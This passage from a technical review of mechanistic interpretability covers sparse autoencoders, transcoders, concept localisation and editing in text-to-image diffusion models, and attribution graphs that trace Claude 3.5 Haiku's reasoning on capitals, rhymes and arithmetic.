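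Some features were far more abstract than the one for Arabic script. One fires on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, and also on division by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. When the researchers fixed this feature at three times its maximum activation, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. Another feature fires on functions that add numbers. When the researchers forced it to activate, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

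These interventions show that the features affect behaviour in the way their labels suggest, but the researchers often set them far above their normal range. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its maximum, which is little evidence of how much the feature contributes on an ordinary prompt.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the data. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have a separate one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. However, several broader features can together identify a borough that lacks its own feature.

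### Features as circuit nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) connected features into circuits in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer and treated each feature as a node. They added error nodes for what the SAEs failed to reconstruct, then estimated every node's effect with averaged gradients, much as EAP-IG does.

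On sentences that test subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison makes the features look more efficient than they are, because a single error node can contain an entire vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance. The circuit that the researchers annotated in detail was smaller, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

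Their most practical experiment removed gender bias from a classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses women, so it could learn gender instead of profession. Its circuit contained 67 features. The researchers read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

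| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

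Removing features worked better than concept bottleneck probing, an existing method that classifies a text by its similarity to a set of chosen concepts. Retraining the classifier on the original biased data then brought its performance close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers chose the neurons, but not the features, using the balanced data. This is strong evidence that the features were useful here, although it comes from a very small model and a bias that is easy to recognise.

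### Transcoders

Marks and colleagues' edges are limited where they pass through an MLP layer, because an SAE can describe the activations before and after the layer but not the computation in between. Suppose features A and B, with activations $a$ and $b$, both feed one neuron, which outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output when $b$ is 0, but raises it by 1 when $b$ is 1. The strength of A's connection therefore depends on the rest of the input, and in a real layer it depends on thousands of neurons at once. Patching or gradients can measure the connection on one prompt, but the result may not hold on another.

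Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the layer itself. A transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict its output:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The formulas are almost the same as an SAE's, but an SAE reproduces the vector it receives, while a transcoder does the work of the layer. The nonlinear step now happens inside features that people can label. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. Between a feature $i$ and a feature $j$ in a later layer, everything on the direct path is linear if we ignore the rescaling of the stream. The contribution of $i$ to the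 input of $j$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ changes with the prompt. If $d_i\cdot e_j$ is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, it contributes 2. On a prompt where feature $i$ is off, it contributes nothing, but the weight is still 0.5. A researcher therefore doesn't need to run any text through the model to find which earlier features could activate feature $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same method to token embeddings. For one GPT-2 small feature, the tokens with the largest weights included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Polish surnames.

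Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. But a transcoder only imitates the MLP's output, and it could compute that output differently from the original neurons. Any circuit traced through it is therefore a hypothesis about the model that needs to be tested by intervention.

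### Errors, splitting and repeated training

SAEs also leave out part of the activations they describe. The error made up 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M and as much as 35% in Claude 3 Sonnet. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with their reconstruction raised the loss by 21% of the amount that removing the MLP would. Part of the error comes from the sparsity penalty. If a feature's true activation is 1 and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss $(1-f)^2+0.2f$ is lowest when the SAE's estimate $f$ is 0.9, so the SAE underestimates the activation even when it has learned the right direction for the feature.

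Error nodes at least make the gap visible, and bigger dictionaries can shrink it. Bricken and colleagues reduced the 21% to 5.5% with 131,072 features. But that is 256 features for every neuron, and they expect that reducing the remaining error will take more and more features.

Bigger dictionaries also split one feature into several. A "San Francisco" feature in Sonnet's smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. In the one-layer model, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features. If the features depend on a dictionary size that the researcher chooses, it's hard to claim that they are the model's own units.

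Bricken and colleagues reply that the model may have families of very similar features, which a small dictionary summarises and a large one separates. The base64 features support this by showing that at least some splits reflect real distinctions. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fires on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The existence of a final, correct set of features is still a conjecture, and features sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

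Training an SAE twice might produce two different dictionaries. The loss doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and the random starting weights could affect how the SAE divides up a family of similar features. Bricken and colleagues found some evidence of stability when they trained a second transformer from different random weights, gave it its own SAE, and looked for counterparts to four features. The correlations between activations were 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for DNA sequences, 0.85 for base64 and 0.92 for Hebrew. The matches are strong, but all four features respond to unusually distinctive text, so we can't infer from them what proportion of a whole dictionary would reappear.

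### Good scores on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good interpretability score means an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to tell real activations from false ones.

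In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, as were several measures of reconstruction quality. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word got a new random embedding each time it appeared. A random transformer still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is very easy to describe.

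This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on average scores, but it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real. Bricken and colleagues had already found that when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, the SAE produced many single-token features and others that made little sense. Heap and colleagues also found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few, a difference the scores didn't reflect. They recommend routine comparisons with random models and better measures of how abstract a feature is.

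### Weak results on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had once named scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes, which classify the activations directly, also take little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

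In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result. They looked for situations where probes built on SAE features should have an advantage, such as finding misleading correlations or poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, SAE features were also no better than raw activation dimensions for locating a variable.

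These tests mostly measure how well SAEs detect concepts that people have already defined and labelled. Marks and colleagues had argued for features because they can reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for, and their classifier experiment needed no balanced labels. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks. They cite the classifier result as promising, along with one study that found misaligned features in a model of human preferences and another that stopped a model from writing regular expressions. But each of the three covers only one example, and their baselines vary in rigour.

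## Locating concepts in text-to-image models, 2022 to 2025

Researchers studying text-to-image models first asked which part of an image each word in the prompt affects, and then which layers produce that effect.

### Where a word acts

In a U-Net such as Stable Diffusion's, every image position gives an attention weight to every position in the encoded prompt. This happens in each head of each cross-attention layer, at each denoising step. In *What the DAAM* (2022), Tang and colleagues turned the weights into a heat map for each word by enlarging them to the size of the image and adding them up:

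$$D_{\text{word}}(p)=\sum_{\text{steps}}\;\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{heads}}a_{p,\text{word}}$$

Here $p$ is a location in the picture and $a_{p,\text{word}}$ is the weight it gives to the word. The map for "dog" is usually brightest where the dog appears.

The cross-attention map for a word measures how much each image location attends to that word's position in the prompt. It doesn't show what information the location receives, because it ignores the value vectors, and the text encoder may already have mixed information from other words into that position. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen tested similar maps of Stable Diffusion by removing parts of the prompt. If removing a word changes the picture, the word matters, but its effect may run through layers that contribute little to the map.

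Kwon and colleagues (2022) changed activations in diffusion models that take no prompt. In the U-Net's bottleneck, where the grid is smallest, they found directions that changed one attribute of the picture. Adding one of these directions during denoising could make a face smile, and the same direction worked on other faces. This is causal evidence because it measures how a change in activations affects the finished picture. But the researchers had trained the directions to produce the changes they wanted, so the model may not use them when it generates a smile without this intervention.

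### Corrupting a prompt and restoring one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the layers that carry a concept in Stable Diffusion. They used causal tracing, which works like activation patching:

1. Generate a picture from a caption such as "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh" and save the activations.
2. Add random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh" and generate again, so that the picture no longer follows the caption.
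3. Repeat the corrupted run, but give one layer its saved activations at every denoising step.
4. Score the new picture against the original caption.

CLIP-Score is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption. To set thresholds for this score, the researchers asked people whether restored pictures matched their captions, using ten prompts per attribute. They then applied the thresholds to a larger set of captions, including 168 about objects, 560 about styles and 560 about colours. They left viewpoint and counting out of the main analysis because the unmodified model often gets these wrong.

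In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers could restore an attribute, and which layers did so varied by attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Overall, Basu and colleagues found more of the effect in self-attention and convolutional blocks than in cross-attention, even though the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

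The result was much simpler for the text encoder, where only the first self-attention layer could restore the picture, and only at the last token of the words describing the attribute. This was true of all four attributes. In language models, earlier researchers had traced facts mostly to MLP layers in the middle of the network.

Basu and colleagues say the U-Net layers they found store knowledge, but restoring a layer's activations shows only that the information is present there. In the clean run, a late layer's activations already contain a partly formed picture in Van Gogh's style, whichever layer introduced the style. Copying them into the corrupted run could bring the style back even if this layer only passes it on. When the researchers added noise to the entire text embedding, restoring certain U-Net layers still produced something close to the original picture. Those activations evidently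 contain the content of the prompt, but that doesn't show where the model learned what a Van Gogh looks like.

### Making "Van Gogh" mean "painting"

The single layer in the text encoder offered a place to edit the model. The researchers' method, DiffQuickFix, changes only the output matrix of that layer's attention. Let $k_i$ be the vector that reaches the matrix for "Van Gogh", and let $v_i$ be what the original matrix $W'$ outputs for "painting". The new matrix $W$ minimises

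$$\sum_i\|Wk_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\|W-W'\|^2$$

The first term makes "Van Gogh" produce the output for "painting", and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. If the matrices and vectors were single numbers, with $W'=2$, $k=1$ and $v=5$, the best $W$ would be 3.5 for $\lambda=1$ and about 4.7 for $\lambda=0.1$. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore gives a more complete edit but changes the matrix more. The problem has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second and is about 1,000 times faster than retraining the U-Net.

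The edits test location better than restoration does. Basu and colleagues removed a concept from the pictures by editing the text encoder's first self-attention layer, but the concept stayed when they applied the same procedure to the other eleven. They also updated a fact so that "President of the United States" produced Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. The CLIP-Score for Trump as president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score for Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The method could remove ten styles or objects at once with similar scores, and in another test it removed 50 artists' styles.

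CLIP-Score is a limited measure of success because a ruined picture would also resemble Van Gogh less, and because it uses CLIP to evaluate edits to a CLIP text encoder. The researchers did check example pictures for side effects, and in these, removing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact.

### A different prompt for a few layers

The method's results depended on the text encoder. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on newer generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still had a single decisive layer in its text encoder, but Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5, did not. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net restored the picture, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect.

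They therefore introduced a different intervention, LocoGen. A few adjacent cross-attention layers receive the prompt "A house in the style of a painting", while all the others receive "A house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture loses the style, those layers control the style. Testing only adjacent layers makes the search feasible. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 54,740 possible sets of three, but only 68 of those sets consist of adjacent layers.

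The search usually found a group of two to five layers. The table gives the number of the first layer in each group. "Facts" in the table means knowledge such as who the British monarch is.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | depends on prompt | depends on prompt | depends on prompt |

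Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the intervention, and confirmed the change in 92.58% of their judgements. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Because its locations match Stable Diffusion's, Basu and colleagues infer that architecture matters more than training data. But the two models also share most of their training, so the match could come from inherited weights. In DeepFloyd, the group of layers for the British monarch started at layer 6 and the group for the US president started at layer 12, so facts had no general location.

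These results don't necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that cross-attention matters little, because the two experiments measure different things. Restoring one layer tests whether that layer alone can bring the style back while all the others still receive a corrupted prompt. LocoGen tests whether the style survives when a few layers don't receive information about it. If the style needs signals from two layers, restoring either one alone fails, while blocking both removes the style.

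Basu and colleagues edited the key and value matrices of the controlling layers, using much the same formula as before. The edits worked on every model in the table except DeepFloyd, though style scores fell less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. They attribute DeepFloyd's failure to its T5 text encoder. In CLIP's text encoder, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the last token of "Van Gogh" contains most of the encoder's information about the name. T5's tokens attend in both directions, so the information is also spread over tokens that the edit doesn't change.

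In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers also narrowed style down to individual dimensions of the key and value vectors, which they call neurons. They ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between prompts with and without a style. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons removed artists' styles, but image quality worsened as more were switched off, perhaps because the same neurons also carry other attributes.

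*Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* instead uses singular value decomposition to split the output-value matrix of each cross-attention head into independent directions, and reports that a concept occupies a small set of them. Setting those directions to zero removed the concept about as well as existing methods did. This describes each head's output more specifically, but it doesn't explain how later layers turn that output into brushstrokes.

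Researchers from the Reliable AI Lab at the University of Maryland worked with Adobe Research on both tracing studies. The lab has also asked whether diffusion transformers localise concepts in the same way. LocoGen doesn't transfer easily to models with joint attention, because it relies on every layer receiving the same text encoding.

### Learned features in image generators

All these searches begin with a concept the researcher has chosen. SAEs offered a way to find features without choosing concepts first. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) describes SAEs for SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in a single denoising step. Each SAE reconstructs the update that one transformer block adds to the U-Net's running activations, rather than a layer's whole activation, so its features describe what that block contributes.

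The researchers found that changing individual features changed pictures in interpretable ways, and that the blocks specialise. One block mostly sets the composition, another adds local detail, and a third affects colour, lighting and style. Although they trained the SAEs only on single-step generation, the features also worked in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL, which takes many steps. This transfer is good evidence that the features aren't specific to one noise level, though a feature's effect may still differ between steps.

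In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) compared layers and denoising steps across several diffusion models, using SAEs that allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. They supported their interpretations by training small classifiers on the models' activations, using four datasets. Like other probes, these classifiers don't show that the generator uses the information they detect.

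Cywiński and Deja's method SAeUron (2025) removes an unwanted concept by training an SAE on activations from many denoising steps, selecting the features that respond most to the concept, and suppressing them during generation. TIDE (2025), designed for diffusion transformers, adapts the SAE to the denoising step. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* describes SAEs as an early-stage method for controlling such models and notes that supervised methods have outperformed them.

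### Real faces and synthetic faces

One 2025 study made the broader claim that diffusion models develop different algorithms for real and synthetic pictures. It compared networks of 262 million parameters on 2,000 synthetic faces and 2,000 photographs from the CelebA dataset. The study's "circuit complexity" score was 0.119 for the photographs and 0.110 for the synthetic faces, a reported ratio of 1.084 ($p<0.001$).

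This ratio is the largest of four, one for each noise level. The synthetic faces scored higher at two of the other levels. The difference also failed to replicate when the author repeated the training from five random seeds, which gave an average ratio of 1.01 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.10. It's also unclear what the score has to do with algorithms, since it correlates at 0.99 with Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a network's output is to its weights.

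The author also identified eight attention heads with functions such as edge detection and texture analysis, naming them largely by how widely each head spreads its attention. The author ablated groups of layers, not individual heads. Removing the middle layers raised the denoising error by 154%, compared with 24% for the earliest layers. This supports the conclusion that some layers matter more than others in this network, but it doesn't identify a circuit or show that faces and synthetic pictures need different ones.

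### Putting a square above a circle

Image generators often put objects in the wrong places. A prompt such as "red square above blue circle" is useful for studying how they place objects because "above" determines a location and "square" determines what appears there.

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers on pictures of two objects, using three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations. Unlike the models with joint attention, these transformers received a fixed text encoding through cross-attention. The encoding came from either T5 or a random encoder. The random encoder gives each word a fixed random vector plus a signal for its position in the prompt, so any representation of what "above" means had to develop inside the diffusion model.

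Both versions placed the objects correctly in more than 80% of pictures. Without the position signal, accuracy fell to 21%, because the model couldn't distinguish a square above a circle from a circle above a square. During training, the models learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour goes with which shape, and finally the spatial relation. These stages were closer together with T5. Okawa and colleagues had earlier studied how diffusion models learn to combine the attributes of a single object.

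With the random encoder, the largest model places the first object in four steps:

1. At the first denoising step, when the canvas is still pure noise, a head in layer 2 compares the word "above" with the position of each image patch. The query and key matrices produce a smooth gradient, with the highest scores at the top of the canvas.
2. The head writes a tag to the high-scoring patches, which marks them as the place for the first object in the prompt.
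3. A head in layer 4 reads the tag. Patches with the tag attend to "square", and this attention is strongest in the middle of the denoising process.
4. The same head writes the visual features of a square to those patches, and further denoising turns them into the object.

The first head's map for "below and to the right" is the sum of its maps for "below" and "right", so the model doesn't need to learn a separate map for each diagonal.

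Wang, Fan and Pan ablated each head's attention to the relevant words. Ablating the layer-2 head's attention to the relation reduced accuracy on spatial relations from 67% to 33%, while ablating other heads had a negligible effect. Ablating the layer-4 head's attention to the object words reduced accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%. Most shapes were still correct, so information about shape must also reach the picture by other routes. The account is also less complete for the second object, because several heads link it to the relation instead of one.

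To test the connection between the heads, the researchers added the layer-2 head's output to the position signals of the image patches and fed the result to the layer-4 head. Patches with this added output attended to "square". Without it, there was no clear pattern. This confirms that the second head can use the first head's output, although the artificial input skips all the other processing that normally happens between them.

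The models with T5 use a different circuit. Hiding the relation words had little effect, but hiding the second shape word reduced accuracy on shapes, colour matching and spatial relations by 50%. T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into that word's vector before the diffusion model receives it. Wang, Fan and Pan estimated the part of the vector that represents each relation. When they subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right", the object moved without changing shape or colour. A head in layer 3 turns this part of the vector into a gradient over the canvas, much as the other model does with the word "above".

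Reading everything from one word makes the model fragile. The table shows how often each version of the largest model got the relation right when the wording changed slightly.

| Wording | Random encoder | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| "red square is above blue circle" | 84% | 81% |
| "red square is above the blue circle" | 86% | 50% |
| "red square above the blue circle" | 84% | 40% |
| "the red square is above the blue circle" | 83% | 53% |

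Adding "the" changes the vector of the second shape word, and the diffusion model seems to process the change as a spatial relation. In 128-pixel-wide images generated with the second wording, the first object was on average 34 pixels too far left relative to the second. T5 mixes information between tokens, which would also explain why Basu and colleagues couldn't edit DeepFloyd through a single token.

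CLIP's encoder causes composition errors too. The Reliable AI Lab found that in "a green bench and a red car", the token "car" often attends to "green". When the lab optimised the text embeddings directly and kept the U-Net fixed, Stable Diffusion 1.4 combined colours, textures and shapes with objects more accurately. So at least some of these errors come from the encoding rather than from limits on what the U-Net can draw.

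There is much less evidence from full-sized generators. Wang, Fan and Pan applied their tools to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained diffusion transformer, and found a few heads strongly associated with spatial relations. But the model's accuracy was better than trivial on only 8 of 30 pairs of objects, so there was little successful behaviour to explain.

Their experiment with the tag is unusual because it tests what one component passes to another. Heat maps, layer swaps and SAE features show where researchers can read or change a concept, but rarely how one component computes the next one's input. Mazur and colleagues make a similar criticism of existing methods for diffusion transformers, and in 2026 they used transcoders to trace these connections in FLUX.

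## Attribution graphs in language models, 2025 to 2026

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to calculate how much one feature contributes to the input of another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this calculation to diagram the steps behind a model's next token on a single prompt. They call the diagram an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly the features active on that prompt, and its edges measure how much one node contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues developed the procedure on 18L, a small 18-layer language model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

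### Replacing the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP layer, which is a problem when several consecutive layers do nearly the same thing. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", these transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

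$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training is much the same as for an ordinary transcoder, with the prediction error summed over all layers. In the Copenhagen example, the seven-step chain collapsed into features at layer 1. Paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

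The replacement model keeps the original attention layers but uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP layer. The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. With this transcoder, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The researchers had excluded easy cases by choosing prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active features per token, and an error of 21.7%.

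### From a prompt to a graph

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't reliably explain any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as an error node, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scale factors at their values in the original run. The local model's outputs match the original's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the mechanisms match, because the error nodes would guarantee the same outputs even if the transcoder were useless.

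Freezing makes every direct path between two features linear. The edge from a source node $s$ to a target feature $t$ is therefore the source's activation multiplied by an effective weight:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top}J^{\,\ell\to\ell_t}\,e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen network carries a signal from source to target, along the residual stream or through attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

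Suppose that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 0.5 and gets input from three nodes (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The total input to "say Austin" is 3.0, which is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 3.0. Setting the "Texas" feature to zero lowers the input to 1.0, and "say Austin" stays on. Reversing the "Texas" activation to −4 lowers the input to −1.0, and "say Austin" switches off. Many of the experiments below use this stronger intervention, so they test whether a feature can change the answer, not only what happens without it.

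Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important nodes, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge, rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. Powers of $A$ measure longer paths, so the total influence of one node on another is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Pruning removes nodes with little influence on the output. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

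Some of the remaining nodes are near-duplicates. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merge the three features by hand into one supernode. Labelling and merging take a lot of work, which *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tries to automate.

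The last step is to change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. The researchers usually alter a whole supernode over a range of layers while holding the rest of the MLP outputs in that range fixed. Lindsey and colleagues point out that features inside the range can then only respond as the graph predicts, so agreement there is trivial. They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence.

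### Texas before Austin

When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it could simply be using a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both this connection and the two-step route through "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by inhibiting one supernode at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

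So the model represents the place and the type of answer separately, and combines them late. Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento", which also supports this conclusion. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states needed stronger injections, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write rhyming poems by improvising each line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. They gave the model the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

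The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. At that position, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", which contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the features for both words there and injected a "green" feature from another poem, the last word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

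The planned word also influenced the words before it. "Rabbit" features contributed to the model's output of "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them made the model write a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about clouds and falling rain, for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

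This is strong evidence that the model can plan a line around its last word. How often it does so is less clear, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned the last word in advance.

### Two paths to 95

For "36+59=", the graph splits into two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 to activate features for sums that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

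Ameisen and colleagues call the "6 and 9" feature a lookup-table feature, and they explain why the model needs this intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. If $p(x,y)$ is the input for $x+y$, then

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3)=p(1,3)+p(2,4)$$

A feature that fired for both 1+4 and 2+3 would also have to fire for 1+3 or 2+4, so no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Detecting that sum requires earlier features that each respond to some of the combinations.

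Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last digit but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, where adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. So the two paths are clearly separate, but the graph doesn't predict which wrong digit will come out.

The same lookup-table feature also fires outside arithmetic problems, in academic citations where the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts a publication year of 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for final digits 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

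When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools, but the graph contains no such procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a different process, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

Ameisen and colleagues note that their features resemble Nikankin and colleagues' rules, but with connections between them. They made labelling mistakes even in arithmetic. Working from ordinary text examples, they first labelled a "6 and 9" feature as "sum ends in 5", and noticed the mistake only when they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete list of inputs exists for a feature about refusals or unknown people.

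### How much the graphs cover

These three examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They describe their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, so the graphs rank connections by importance fairly well. They are worse at predicting a change's effects many layers later. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with every further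 layer.

Cross-layer features can cause a mismatch between the graph and the model's mechanism. In the ordinary transcoders' graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforced each other. The simpler cross-layer graph omits this back-and-forth, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model works this way.

### Open tools

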